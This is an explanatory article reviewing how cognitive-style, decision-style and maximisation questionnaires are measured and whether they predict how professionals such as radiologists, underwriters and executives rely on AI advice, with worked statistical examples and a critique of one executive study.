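# Cognitive and decision styles as predictors of how professionals use AI advice

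## Styles, advice and how both are measured

Cognitive style is a person's preferred way of taking in and organising information, and decision style is a person's habitual way of making choices, such as working through the options or following a hunch. Psychologists have studied these preferences for more than half a century and usually measure them with questionnaires. Doctors, managers and forecasters now work with AI models that suggest a diagnosis, a plan or a number, and one doctor can change her diagnosis after seeing the same output that leaves her colleague's unchanged. If people differ in lasting ways in how they handle information, a short questionnaire might predict how each professional will respond to the advice.

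The more obvious predictors of who benefits from AI advice have done poorly. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) compared how 140 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without help from the same AI system. The radiologists gave each possible finding a probability from 0 to 100, and the researchers measured how much the AI changed their error. It cut one radiologist's average error by 1.4 points and raised another's by 1.3. Some of that spread is chance, but after the researchers corrected for it, the half that gained more still improved by 0.47 points on average, while the other half got worse by 0.36. Years of experience, specialism in chest imaging, earlier use of AI tools and accuracy without AI did not predict who would gain.

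Expertise also does not reliably predict whether clinicians take AI advice. The scoping review *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (2025) lists four studies in which experts agreed with AI recommendations less often than novices, and seven that found no clear relationship. Psychological differences might explain these results, but the results are not evidence that they do.

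### Style, ability, personality and expertise

Definitions of cognitive style are broad. Armstrong and Qi (2020), in *The Influence of Leader-Follower Cognitive Style Similarity on Followers’ Organizational Citizenship Behaviors*, define it as consistent differences in how people perceive, think, solve problems, learn, decide and relate to others. Most instruments measure only part of this, such as whether someone prefers details to the overall picture, or a step-by-step method to a quick impression.

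Cognitive style is how a person tends to think, whereas ability is how well they think. Selart (2026) writes in *Cognitive Style Shaped by Framing* that more ability is better, whereas a style suits some tasks and not others. A very intelligent accountant may like to work from first impressions, and a less able one may prefer checklists. Expertise differs from both because it is what a person has learned about a field. A dermatologist and a first-year student can both prefer systematic analysis and still see very different things in the same photograph of a mole.

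Scott and Bruce's definition, as quoted in *Personality traits, emotional intelligence and decision-making styles in Lebanese universities medical students*, describes decision style as a learned habit, "a habit-based propensity to react in a certain way", and explicitly not a personality trait. Their 1995 General Decision-Making Style questionnaire (GDMS) scores five styles: rational, intuitive, dependent (leaning on other people's advice), avoidant (putting decisions off) and spontaneous (deciding on the spot). According to *Decision-making styles in the context of colorectal cancer screening*, people may use several of these styles and prefer one in a particular setting.

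Cognitive style is easier to separate from ability and personality in theory than in a test. *The Intelligent Attitude* distinguishes typical-performance tests, in which people report what they like to do, from maximum-performance tests, in which they solve problems. Need-for-cognition questionnaires, which measure how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, are typical-performance tests. The Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of problems whose intuitive answers are wrong, is a maximum-performance test.

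*Analytic and holistic cognitive style as a set of independent manifests* (Lacko, Prošek and colleagues, 2023) recounts that critics saw the older performance tests of style as ability tests under another name, and found the later questionnaires too close to personality. The two kinds of measure also often fail to correlate with each other. In Selart's experiment, 72 students took a performance test of style in which they searched for simple shapes inside complex patterns against the clock. Their scores correlated at .38 with their intelligence test scores, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one. *Meta-analytic relations between thinking styles and intelligence* (2021) likewise found a positive relation between a reflective style and intelligence across 58 samples and 15,569 adults. Unless researchers also measured intelligence, a finding that analytic people use AI well may therefore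 reflect intelligence rather than style.

### One scale or two

Some questionnaires treat intuition and analysis as opposites. *The Cognitive Style Index* (1996) presents one that Allinson and Hayes built for managers and professionals, with almost 1,000 adults taking part in its development. It gives a single score from highly intuitive to highly analytic. (The Cognitive Style Indicator, or CoSI, is a different questionnaire.) Other questionnaires give two scores, such as the 40-item Rational-Experiential Inventory, which is described in *Latent Profile Analysis of Generic Conspiracy Beliefs* (2026). People rate statements from 1 to 5, and "I like to rely on my intuitive impressions" counts towards a different scale from "I prefer complex problems to simple problems".

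The choice between one scale and two matters most for people with an unusual mix of styles, such as those who score high on both or low on both. Suppose one manager rates every intuitive and every analytic statement 5, and another rates them all 1. Two scales show that the first enjoys both ways of thinking and the second enjoys neither. A single scale puts both managers at the midpoint because it scores intuitive answers against analytic ones. A researcher with only a single score also cannot tell whether somebody followed an AI's advice because he likes analysis more or because he trusts his gut less.

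Wang, Highhouse and colleagues pooled results from 27,501 people in *Meta‐analytic Investigations of the Relation Between Intuition and Analysis* (2015) and found intuition and analysis uncorrelated. If the two were opposite ends of one dimension, they would have had a strong negative correlation. Armstrong and Qi object that the pooled instruments were designed to measure the two separately, so the lack of correlation was no surprise. They also cite several factor analyses (tests of how many dimensions underlie a set of answers) that supported one dimension for the Cognitive Style Index. Hodgkinson and Sadler-Smith had argued for two dimensions in that same questionnaire in *Reflections on reflections... on the nature of intuition* (2003).

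The objection has some force, but it also applies to questionnaires that set intuition against analysis, because their format makes the two opposites. When people can rate each separately, their liking for one barely predicts their liking for the other. This favours using two scores to find out which preference goes with taking advice. Wang and colleagues also warn that measures of analysis are not interchangeable, so two studies of "analytic" professionals may have measured different things.

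### What people do with advice

Most experiments on AI advice borrow a design from research on human advisers. The participant gives an answer, sees the advice and then gives a final answer. Researchers need the first answer to tell whether the advice changed anything. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 papers on reliance on AI advice, and 20 used this sequence. Twenty of the 22 recruited lay people or online workers, so the review offers little evidence about professionals.

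The simplest measure is agreement, the share of cases in which the final answer matches the AI's. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, regard it as a poor measure of reliance, since the person may have held that answer before seeing the advice. The switch fraction avoids this problem by including only cases in which the first answer differed from the AI's. It is the share of those cases in which the person then switched to the AI's answer. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (2026), clinicians made 1,300 assessments of ear images, and their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499. They accepted the AI's diagnosis in 395 of those, a switch fraction of 79%. The fraction was 66% for professors and 84% for senior residents.

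For numerical answers, researchers use the weight of advice, which is the share of the distance from a first estimate to the advice that a person moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a sales manager first forecasts 100 units, the AI advises 150, and the manager settles on 120, the weight is 20 / 50, or 0.4. A weight of 0 means the manager kept the first forecast, and a weight of 1 means the manager adopted the AI's.

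The ratio is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the denominator is zero. When the two are close, an ordinary revision can produce a very large weight. If the advice had been 102 instead of 150, a manager who moved from 100 to 120 would have a weight of 10. With advice of 150, a manager who moves away from it, from 100 to 80, has a weight of −0.4. The version that Campagner and colleagues print uses absolute values, so it gives this manager a weight of 0.4, the same as the manager who moved towards the advice. The weight carries little information on yes-or-no questions, because a person can only keep the first answer or switch.

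The forecasting experiment in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) shows how much the method of calculation can affect the measured weight of advice. The researchers dropped rounds in which the advice was within five units of the first forecast and limited the remaining ratios to the range from 0 to 1. By this method, participants gave an average weight of 0.41 to a personal AI and 0.44 to a human expert. Both averages were 0.55 under an alternative method that counts rounds more heavily when the gap between forecast and advice is wide.

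### Appropriate reliance

None of these measures depends on whether the advice was right. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. For example, three doctors might each answer the same 100 yes-or-no cases with an AI that is right in 80 of them.

| | Right advice followed (of 80) | Wrong advice followed (of 20) | Agreement with the AI | Appropriate responses |
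|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A | 80 | 20 | 100% | 80% |
| Doctor B | 72 | 4 | 76% | 88% |
| Doctor C | 64 | 12 | 76% | 72% |

Doctor A relies on the AI most and repeats all its mistakes. Doctors B and C agree with it equally often, but B is much better at telling good advice from bad. A questionnaire that perfectly predicted how often doctors agree with the AI would give B and C the same score.

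Researchers differ over which cases should count. Ten of the 22 papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed take what they call the traditional view, which considers only the advice and the final answer, as the table does. Under that rule, a doctor who starts out wrong, sees equally wrong advice and keeps her answer has over-relied, although the AI may not have influenced her. Another ten papers use a pair of rates that exclude such cases. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases with a wrong initial answer and correct advice in which the person switched to the AI's answer. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases with a correct initial answer and wrong advice in which the person kept the initial answer.

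These rates count only the cases where advice could help or harm, so they are based on far fewer cases. Suppose Doctor B, the best performer in the table, was right from the start, and stayed right, in 70 of the 80 cases with right advice. Her relative AI reliance would then be based on the other ten. She followed right advice 72 times in all, so she switched to the right answer in only two of those ten, which gives her a relative AI reliance of 20%.

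### Trust and understanding

Trust is an attitude, whereas reliance is behaviour. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, and reliance as acting on that party's advice. Researchers commonly measure trust with ratings. A nurse may trust a system but overrule it because she feels sure of her own answer, or doubt it but follow it because she has no time to check. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), a pilot experiment mostly with nurses, participants on average trusted incorrect recommendations less than correct ones but still accepted half of the incorrect ones.

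A person understands an explanation if they grasp why the model gave its answer. Experiments often measure this only through people's own ratings, but people can find an explanation clear and still misread what the model did. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites earlier research in which explanations improved understanding without changing reliance, and other research in which an explanation increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. A style score that predicts how clear people find an explanation may therefore not predict whether they take the advice.

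### Correlations, main effects and interactions

A correlation measures how closely two things rise and fall together across people, on a scale from −1 through 0 to 1. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's self-reported reliance on an AI system correlated at .425 with how often they followed its recommendations. The square of that number is .181, so differences in the ratings account for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. If both measures follow a bell curve, then in about 64% of randomly chosen pairs of participants, the one with the higher rating also follows the AI more often, compared with 50% by chance. This is a respectable link across a group, but it is a weak basis for predicting what one colleague will do and doesn't show what causes what.

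A main effect is a trait's overall association with an outcome. *Thinking Styles and Decision Making*, a meta-analysis by Phillips, Fletcher and colleagues, pooled 89 samples with 17,704 people and found a correlation of .11 between a reflective style and correct answers on a range of decision tasks. At that correlation, the more reflective of two randomly chosen people would do better about 54% of the time. An interaction is an association that changes with another variable. In the same meta-analysis, for example, time pressure weakened the link between reflection and performance.

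The key variable in studying how people use AI advice is whether the advice is correct. Suppose half of it is, and analytic people follow 90% of the correct advice and 30% of the incorrect advice, while everyone else follows 70% and 50%. Both groups follow 60% of the advice overall, so analytic style has no main effect on reliance, but it has a large interaction with correctness. The analytic group uses the AI better because it follows more of the correct advice and less of the incorrect advice.

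*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a test of this kind for explanations rather than a personal trait. Adding explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the effect of explanations on whether people followed the AI did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice, so the gain is not evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. When an AI is usually right, people will also score better if they just follow more of all its advice.

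## The Cognitive Style Indicator, the Decision Styles Scale and the maximisation scales

To test whether a style changes how people respond to right and wrong advice, researchers need to measure the style. The Cognitive Style Indicator (CoSI) measures cognitive style, the Decision Styles Scale measures decision style, and the maximisation scales measure how far people hold out for the best option. All are self-report questionnaires, so the scores depend on how well people know their own habits and how candidly they report them.

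### The Cognitive Style Indicator

Researchers at Vlerick Leuven Gent Management School in Belgium developed the CoSI because they wanted a questionnaire short enough for firms to use. One existing questionnaire had 120 items and needed a trained rater. Van den Broeck, Vanderheyden and Cools (2003), in *The field of cognitive styles*, described an early version with 27 items and four styles. They started from the familiar contrast between analytic thinkers, who reason from facts and details, and holistic thinkers, who go by intuition and the overall picture, and added a contrast between people who like abstract ideas and people who like practical matters. Analytic thinkers have a knowing style if they prefer ideas and a planning style if they prefer practical matters. Holistic thinkers who prefer ideas have a creating style, while those who prefer practical matters have a cooperating style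 and gather information by listening to others.

*Individual differences in cognitive styles* (2003), by the same researchers, reported factor analyses that supported all four styles, but they soon dropped the cooperating style. In *The cognitive style indicator*, Cools, Van den Broeck and Bouckenooghe (2006) found three styles in three samples: 5,924 employees in a study of career decisions, 1,580 people who used an online competence tool, and 635 MBA students. Scores were also related as expected to other style questionnaires and to characteristics of people's work. The three-style version, which Cools and Van den Broeck published in a journal in 2007, has no scale for how people treat what others tell them, the part of the original design closest to taking advice.

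The Cognitive Style Indicator (CoSI) has 18 items, each rated from 1 to 5. The UBC Sauder business school's reference page, *Cognitive Style Indicator (CoSI)*, gives a sample item for each style. Four items measure knowing ("I want to have a full understanding of all problems"), seven measure planning ("Developing a clear plan is very important to me") and seven measure creating ("I like to contribute to innovative solutions"). Each style is scored separately, so a person can score high or low on all three.

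Researchers judge the reliability of such a scale partly by its internal consistency, which is high when people who agree with one item tend to agree with the rest. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha, and by a common rule of thumb it should be at least .70. If the items vary to a similar degree, alpha depends only on the number of items (k) and the average correlation between them (r):

alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

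A long scale can therefore reach a high alpha even if its items are only loosely related.

Cools, De Pauw and Vanderheyden (2009), in *Cognitive Styles in an International Perspective*, gave the CoSI to 300 management and MBA students in Belgium, about a third of whom had jobs and studied part-time. They also gave it to 86 bank employees and 160 students in South Africa. The Belgian alphas were .76 for knowing, .86 for planning and .81 for creating, and the South African ones were .77, .84 and .72. By the formula for standardised alpha, the Belgian figures imply that the average correlation between items is about .44 for knowing and .47 for planning, so knowing has the lower alpha mainly because it has four items and planning has seven.

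The same data show whether knowing and planning are two separate styles. Cools and colleagues dropped one negatively worded item that had performed badly, then compared three ways of grouping the rest. They used the comparative fit index to measure how well each grouping reproduced the pattern of answers, with .90 as the minimum acceptable value.

| Grouping of the items | Fit in Belgium | Fit in South Africa |
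|---|---|---|
| One style | .54 | .80 |
| Two styles: knowing and planning together, creating apart | .80 | .87 |
| Three styles | .92 | .91 |

Only the three-style grouping fit acceptably in either country. Splitting the analytic pole improved the fit greatly in Belgium and modestly in South Africa, so the evidence for the split is good but comes more from the Belgian students.

The planning score may simply measure conscientiousness, one of the five broad traits that personality psychologists use. The two correlated at .67 in Belgium, where the researchers measured conscientiousness with a single item, but at only .24 in South Africa. The knowing score is much less open to this objection because its correlations with conscientiousness were .15 and .19. *Unkept promises of cognitive styles* reports that personality questionnaires predicted scores well on two other style instruments, the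 Cognitive Style Index and the questionnaire that sorts people into adaptors and innovators. It predicts the same for other style questionnaires but does not test them. If planners followed AI advice more than other people, a researcher would need to measure conscientiousness separately to know whether the planning score improved the prediction.

### Knowing, planning and a model's output

Older questionnaires give an analytic person a single score, whatever kind of analysis the person likes. One of the 38 items on the Cognitive Style Index is "Formal plans are more of a hindrance than a help in my work". UBC Sauder's *Cognitive Style (CSI)* describes the analytic end of that questionnaire as an emphasis on reasoning, detail and structure. Someone who loves data but hates procedures will agree with some analytic statements, reject others and score near the middle.

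The CoSI separates these preferences. Cools and colleagues describe people who score high on knowing as wanting accuracy and deciding by thoroughly analysing facts and figures. People who score high on planning want certainty and an orderly process. They are self-disciplined, attached to habits and rather closed to new ideas.

These differences could affect how professionals use a model's output. Suppose a bank gives its loan officers a model that estimates each applicant's probability of default. An officer with a strong knowing style might check which records the model used and whether about one in five applicants with a 20% estimate default. An officer with a strong planning style might care more about when to consult the estimate and what figure should trigger a refusal. That officer may follow the model faithfully, even when it is wrong, if the bank makes it a fixed step in its procedure.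 If the model is optional, the officer may not use it because the old routine works.

People who score high on knowing should then show a bigger gap between how often they follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice, provided the checks are any good. People who score high on planning should agree with the AI more when it is part of their routine and less when it interrupts that routine, but they should be no better at telling right advice from wrong. Merging the two styles into one analytic score could obscure these effects or cancel them out.

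However, an officer who wants to analyse a model's output may not be able to, and one who likes facts may find plausible facts to support a wrong estimate. The knowing style would therefore predict appropriate reliance only among people who had useful information to check and the skill to check it. The effect of the creating style is even harder to predict. According to Cools and colleagues, people who score high on it start from gut feeling and then turn to objective data. They might form their own view of an applicant before looking at the model's output, which could protect them from its mistakes or make them dismiss it.

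Some workplace evidence suggests that knowing and planning have different consequences. AlReshaid, Erturk and colleagues (2025), in *Are we on the same wavelength?*, gave the CoSI to 36 supervisors and 189 of their subordinates. Working relationships were best where supervisor and subordinate both scored high on knowing, or both scored high on creating. In those pairs, better relationships were also associated with closer agreement between the two about the supervisor's leadership. The researchers found no significant effects for planning. This pattern is consistent with a real difference between knowing and planning, but a significant result for one and a non-significant result for the other do not prove that the two results differ. The study also examined how people get on with each other rather than how they use AI models.

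### The CoSI and AI

No published study appears to have given the CoSI to people who were receiving AI advice or interpreting a model's output. The nearest is a classroom study, *Research on the Impacts of Cognitive Style and Computational Thinking* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2022). In it, 65 students of engineering and computer science and 39 students of education took a three-hour introduction to AI, built and trained a small model by arranging visual blocks, and then filled in a modified 14-item version of the CoSI.

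The two groups had almost the same scores, and none of the differences was significant. On the 1-to-5 scale, the science students averaged 3.72 for knowing, 3.87 for planning and 3.78 for creating, and the education students averaged 3.65, 3.77 and 3.78. Wang and colleagues took the similarity as a sign that visual courses make AI easier for students from different backgrounds to learn, but the design cannot support that conclusion. The students filled in the questionnaire only once, after the course, so nobody knows whether their scores had changed. With groups of this size, the study could also reliably detect only differences larger than about half a standard deviation.

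More importantly, the researchers compared the styles of two groups of students. They did not measure whether students with different styles differed in accepting a model's answers, catching its errors or understanding its output, so the study provides no evidence for or against the predictions about the loan officers. Results from questionnaires that score only rational and intuitive styles cannot test those predictions either, because these questionnaires do not separate the knowing style from the planning style.

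### The Decision Styles Scale

*The Development and Validation of the Rational and Intuitive Decision Styles Scale* (Hamilton, Shih and Mohammed, 2016) presents the Decision Styles Scale, a ten-item questionnaire designed to fix conceptual and measurement problems in earlier ones. Across five independent samples, the items formed a clear pattern with high internal consistency. Scores correlated as expected with other measures of decision-making and with the five broad personality traits.

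Five items measure the rational style and five the intuitive style, and people rate each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). *Rational and intuitive decision style scale items* lists the items with instructions for people to describe themselves as they are now, not as they wish to be. This is sensible because many professionals would like to think that they weigh the evidence. The rational items cover gathering information, evaluating alternatives, considering risks and benefits, investigating facts and weighing several factors. The intuitive items cover gut feelings, hunches, intuition, first impressions and feelings.

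One person can score high on both the rational and intuitive parts of the Decision Styles Scale. A ward manager, for example, could strongly agree that "Investigating the facts is an important part of my decision making process" and that "My initial hunch about decisions is generally what I follow". She may look into every case and usually still prefer her first idea afterwards.

The separation is not quite complete, however. One intuitive item asks about relying "mainly" on gut feelings, and another about weighing feelings "more than analysis". A person who values both equally has reason to rate these two items lower. If she rates them 3 and the other three intuitive items 5, her intuitive average is 4.2, but her rational average can still be 5. Someone who fully uses both styles may therefore score as slightly more rational than intuitive.

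Separate scores for each style let researchers study combinations of styles. *Challenging the doctrine of “non-discerning” decision-making* reports two studies of intuitive and analytic styles in a simulated setting where it is hard to learn from experience. People who strongly preferred both styles, or had little preference for either, performed better than those who strongly preferred only one. Teams showed the same pattern. The researchers also noticed afterwards that cognitive ability correlated highly with performance in the two successful combinations but not in the other two. Style may therefore have affected performance partly by letting able people use their ability.

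A study that tested each score separately could miss such an interaction. Suppose doctors who score high on both styles or low on both use an AI well, while doctors who score high on only one use it badly. If the four groups are the same size, doctors with high rational scores do as well on average as doctors with low ones, and the same is true of intuitive scores.

The Decision Styles Scale barely covers other people's input. The older General Decision-Making Style questionnaire (GDMS) covers it more fully, because one of its five styles is dependent. It has 25 items, five for each style. In *A cross-sectional survey assessing factors associated with reading cancer screening information*, the alphas ranged from .72 to .80, and one item for the dependent style was "I rarely make important decisions without consulting other people".

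Researchers already use the GDMS in settings close to AI advice. *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty* (2026) used it in the survey before its experiment. The items on the dependent scale refer to consulting people, so the scale may not predict reliance on AI, although it looks like the natural predictor. A surgeon who never operates without a colleague's opinion may see an AI as another colleague, or as a machine that makes the colleague's opinion even more necessary.

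### The maximisation scales

In the 1950s Herbert Simon argued that people cannot find the best option in most real decisions, because there are too many options and people have too little capacity to compare them. Instead they satisfice, meaning they stop at an option that is good enough. *On the meaning and measurement of maximization* (Cheek and Schwartz, 2016) describes how, in 2002, Schwartz and colleagues used this idea to distinguish between people. They proposed that some people are maximisers, who try to make the best choice, and others are satisficers.

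Schwartz and colleagues' Maximization Scale has 13 items. When they analysed the answers, the items fell into three groups: high standards ("I never settle for second best"), searching through alternatives (such as flicking between television channels while trying to watch one programme) and finding decisions difficult (such as choosing a present for a friend). They nevertheless added all 13 items into one total for their studies. People with high totals reported more regret, perfectionism and depression, and less happiness, optimism and satisfaction with life.

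Maximisers sometimes did better than satisficers. In a study of university students looking for jobs, which Cheek and Schwartz also describe, maximisers found posts that paid about $7,500 more on average, but they were often less satisfied with their decisions. The usual explanation was that people who keep comparing options also keep noticing what they have given up.

#### Short and revised scales

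Other researchers soon questioned the scale. Its alpha in the original studies was .71, only just above the usual minimum, and *Adaptive aspects of maximizing in times of COVID-19* reports .677 for the whole scale and between .57 and .59 for each of the three parts. Some items are also dated, including one about renting videos.

Nenkov and colleagues analysed answers from more than 5,000 people in 2008 and found the same three groups of items. They proposed a six-item short form, with two items for each group, that performed better than the original. However, shorter scales need more strongly correlated items to reach the same alpha. Two items must correlate at .54 for an alpha of .70, whereas seven items need an average correlation of only .25.

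Diab, Gillespie and Highhouse (2008), in *Are maximizers really unhappy?*, raised a more basic objection. They suspected that maximisers appeared unhappy because of the questionnaire rather than because of maximising itself. Their nine-item Maximizing Tendency Scale focuses on the pursuit of the best option and leaves out difficulty in deciding. Scores on the original scale were more strongly linked to regret, indecisiveness and neuroticism than scores on the new one, so whether maximisers appeared unhappy depended on which scale a researcher used.

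The new scale still mixed searching for options with wanting the best. *Testing the convergent validity, domain generality, and temporal stability of selected measures* gives one of its items as "I am uncomfortable making decisions before I know all of my options", which reflects both. In 2015, Dalal and colleagues produced a seven-item version that focuses on refusing to lower one's standards.

*The Maximization Inventory* (Turner, Rim and colleagues, 2012) presents a measure with separate scales for searching, difficulty and satisficing, but none for high standards. The first two scales have 12 items each and the third has 10, all answered from 1 to 6 (*The Effect of a 3-Minute Mindfulness Intervention*). The older view, summarised in *Validation of the Maximizing Tendency Scale in a Spanish Nursing Population*, treats maximising and satisficing as opposite ends of one trait. Separate scores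 allow for a person who searches widely and also accepts that at some point a decision has to be good enough.

The seven-item scale and the inventory's two maximising scales thus share no component, although researchers may describe people who score high on either as maximisers. *What does it mean to maximize?* (Cheek and Goebel, 2020) lists 14 definitions and scales of maximising, of which 13 include high standards and eight include difficulty in deciding.

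#### One trait or three

Cheek and Goebel tested whether difficulty in deciding belongs with the other components of maximising. They gave 336 online workers the seven-item scale for high standards, Turner and colleagues' scales for searching and difficulty, and an indecisiveness questionnaire. Difficulty correlated at .85 with indecisiveness, which is about as high as ordinary measurement error allows, so the two are hard to tell apart. Difficulty correlated at .20 with searching and had no detectable correlation with high standards (−.01).

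High standards and searching are related but separate. They correlated at .44, so they share about 19% of their variance. Cheek and Schwartz treat them as two components of maximising: the goal of getting the best and the strategy of searching for it. They argue that difficulty can be a cause or a result of maximising but is not part of it. For example, a maximiser with only three options may find the best one easily.

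Rim, Turner and colleagues (2011), in *Studies of the dimensionality, correlates, and meaning of measures*, give a reason to score even those two components separately. High standards correlated with well-being and an analytical style, while searching and difficulty both correlated with regret and procrastination. The results also made them doubt that high standards amount to maximising at all, since a person can want an excellent outcome without comparing every option. Cheek and Schwartz would reply that a maximiser has both the goal and the strategy. Either way, researchers learn more from separate scores than from a total.

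Cheek and Goebel's correlations are enough to show how the choice of scale can reverse a conclusion. Suppose someone asks whether maximisers are indecisive. If each component counts equally, the correlation between a combined score and indecisiveness is the sum of the components' correlations with indecisiveness, divided by the standard deviation of the combined score. For all three components, this gives:

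(−.15 + .08 + .85) / √(3 + 2 × (.44 − .01 + .20)) = .78 / 2.06 = .38

| What counts as maximising | Correlation with indecisiveness |
|---|---|
| High standards | −.15 |
| Searching | .08 |
| High standards and searching | −.04 |
| High standards, searching and difficulty | .38 |

Every row covers the same 336 people. With the three-part score, maximisers appear clearly indecisive. With the two-part score the relation disappears, and with high standards alone maximisers are slightly more decisive than other people. If a future study found that maximisers hesitate over an AI's recommendation, the first thing to check would be whether its scale included difficulty in deciding.

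Even the narrower scales can include items that describe the outcome they are used to predict. *Maximization delays decision-making in acute care nursing* reports that nurses who scored higher on the seven-item scale took longer to choose a course of action in written cases. But one item on the scale is "I will wait for the best option, no matter how long it takes". Nurses who agree with it are reporting a willingness to delay, so the scale and the timings may partly measure the same habit. The result is still useful because it shows that what nurses said about themselves matched what they did.

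Many items on the original Maximization Scale are about shopping, television and presents. Psychologists have generally assumed that a person who maximises in one area of life does so in others, but *Maximizing Without Borders* notes that few had tested this directly. A radiologist may spend a month choosing a car yet be content with a diagnosis that is good enough to start treatment. Researchers do give the scale to working people. In *Can professionals “keep the tiller straight” in organizations?*, for example, professionals completed both it and the GDMS. Items about work would be a safer choice for predicting how people use a model at work.

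### One underwriter's scores

Suppose that Ines, an underwriter, sets insurance premiums using a model that suggests a figure for each customer. She fills in the CoSI, the Decision Styles Scale and the original Maximization Scale, which uses ratings from 1 to 7.

| Scale | Number of items | Sum of ratings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoSI: knowing (1–5) | 4 | 19 | 4.75 |
| CoSI: planning (1–5) | 7 | 17 | 2.43 |
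| CoSI: creating (1–5) | 7 | 28 | 4.00 |
| Decision Styles Scale: rational (1–5) | 5 | 23 | 4.60 |
| Decision Styles Scale: intuitive (1–5) | 5 | 18 | 3.60 |
| Maximization Scale: high standards (1–7) | 3 | 20 | 6.67 |
| Maximization Scale: searching (1–7) | 6 | 26 | 4.33 |
| Maximization Scale: difficulty (1–7) | 4 | 6 | 1.50 |

Ines likes facts and new ideas and dislikes procedure. If a researcher pooled her knowing and planning items into one analytic score, she would average 36 / 11, or 3.27, and seem to have no strong preference. On the Decision Styles Scale she scores above the midpoint on both the rational and intuitive styles, which could not be seen on a single scale from intuitive to rational.

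Her maximising total is 52, an average of 4 per item, the midpoint of the scale. Her colleague Marek also has a total of 52, with 10 for high standards, 19 for searching and 23 for difficulty. Only the separate scores show that Ines wants the best and decides easily, while Marek has modest standards and finds decisions hard.

Small differences between scores mean little because measurement error could produce them. In Wang and colleagues' student sample, the knowing scores had a standard deviation of 0.64 and an alpha of .85. The typical measurement error is the standard deviation multiplied by √(1 − alpha), which here is about 0.25 points. A rough 95% range around Ines's knowing score therefore extends half a point either way, up to the top of the scale. The gap between her knowing and planning scores is far too large to be measurement error, but her 0.75-point lead for knowing over creating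 is only just larger than error could produce.

Suppose the model suggests a premium of £900 for a customer whom Ines would have charged £1,200. Her knowing and rational scores suggest that she will look at the data behind the figure. Her low planning score suggests that she may do so in her own way, even if the firm has a checklist. Her intuitive score suggests that she will be drawn somewhat towards £1,200, and her high standards suggest that she will not accept £900 merely because it is good enough. These expectations follow from the wording of the items and do not produce a single forecast, since she could settle on £900, £1,200 or a premium in between without contradicting any of her answers.

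## Executives and other people who defer decisions

Ines's scores don't show whether she would like the model to set the premium for her, because none of her three questionnaires has a scale for leaving decisions to someone else. There are two main studies of whether that habit predicts reliance on AI. In one, senior executives answered questions about a single imaginary investment. In the other, members of the public could consult ChatGPT while they sorted food facts from myths.

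### An AI recommends an investment

In *The Human Factor in AI-Based Decision-Making* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2021), Meissner and Keding asked 140 senior executives in the United States to make the same decision about whether to invest in a new technology that could open up business opportunities. They told every executive that an AI system for evaluating such opportunities had recommended investing. The executives then said how likely they were to invest, how much they would commit and what input they would want from AI. CIO Dive, a trade publication that interviewed both researchers, describes the decision as hypothetical, so neither the executives nor their firms had money at stake.

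Meissner and Keding distinguish four decision styles: rational, dependent, avoidant and intuitive-spontaneous. The last combines two of the five styles in the General Decision-Making Style questionnaire (GDMS). Combining them hides a difference, because an executive can rely on intuition and still take a month to decide.

The executives responded differently to the same AI recommendation. Rational executives seemed reluctant to lose autonomy, while avoidant ones, who usually put decisions off, were happy to delegate responsibility to the AI. Others welcomed the recommendation but were also confident about making strategic choices without one. Depending on their decision style, some executives would have invested up to 18% more than others.

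From these results Meissner and Keding derive three archetypes:

- Skeptics do not follow the AI's recommendation. They are analytical, want to understand the details before they commit themselves, and distrust a system whose workings they cannot see.
- Interactors weigh the recommendation against their own view and treat the AI as one tool among many.
- Delegators largely hand the decision to the AI, which speeds things up and lowers the risk they feel they are taking personally.

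The article gives no coefficients, no number of executives in each group and no method for sorting them. The 140 executives may have formed three distinct clusters, or they may have been spread evenly between wanting full control and wanting none, in which case the boundaries are arbitrary. The four styles also do not fully match the three archetypes. Rational executives resemble the skeptics and avoidant executives resemble the delegators, but the article does not indicate where dependent or intuitive-spontaneous executives belong. This gap matters most for the dependent style, the one defined by seeking advice.

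There is even less evidence for the motives behind the archetypes. Meissner and Keding suggest that skeptics can suffer from an illusion of control and that delegators may use the AI as insurance against blame. Both explanations are plausible, but asking executives how much they would invest cannot show whether either is true. An executive may also delegate because she thinks the AI is good at evaluating investments.

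### Following the AI or liking the investment

Because the AI always recommended investing, the study cannot distinguish executives who followed the advice from those who liked the technology anyway. An executive who would have committed $5 million before hearing the advice and one who would have committed nothing could both answer $5 million, though only the second changed their decision. If the AI had advised half of the executives against the investment, those who liked the technology would still have wanted to invest, while those who followed the advice would not.

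In a press release from MIT Sloan Management Review (2021), Keding said that "the same behavioral patterns remain relevant whether or not AI is involved". ESCP Business School, where both researchers worked, likewise reports that people do not change their decision styles when they use AI. If so, the 18% difference might have appeared with advice from a human consultant, or with no advice at all. Decision style would then predict how executives invest, but perhaps not how they respond to AI. The published description mentions no group without AI advice, so readers cannot check this.

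The study also did not score the advice as right or wrong. If the technology would have failed, the skeptics made the best decision and the delegators the worst. Meissner and Keding warn that skeptics underestimate AI and overestimate themselves, but showing this would require cases in which the AI was right and the skeptics were wrong. They also advise companies to combine the archetypes in teams so that their tendencies balance out, but the study did not test this because it examined individuals.

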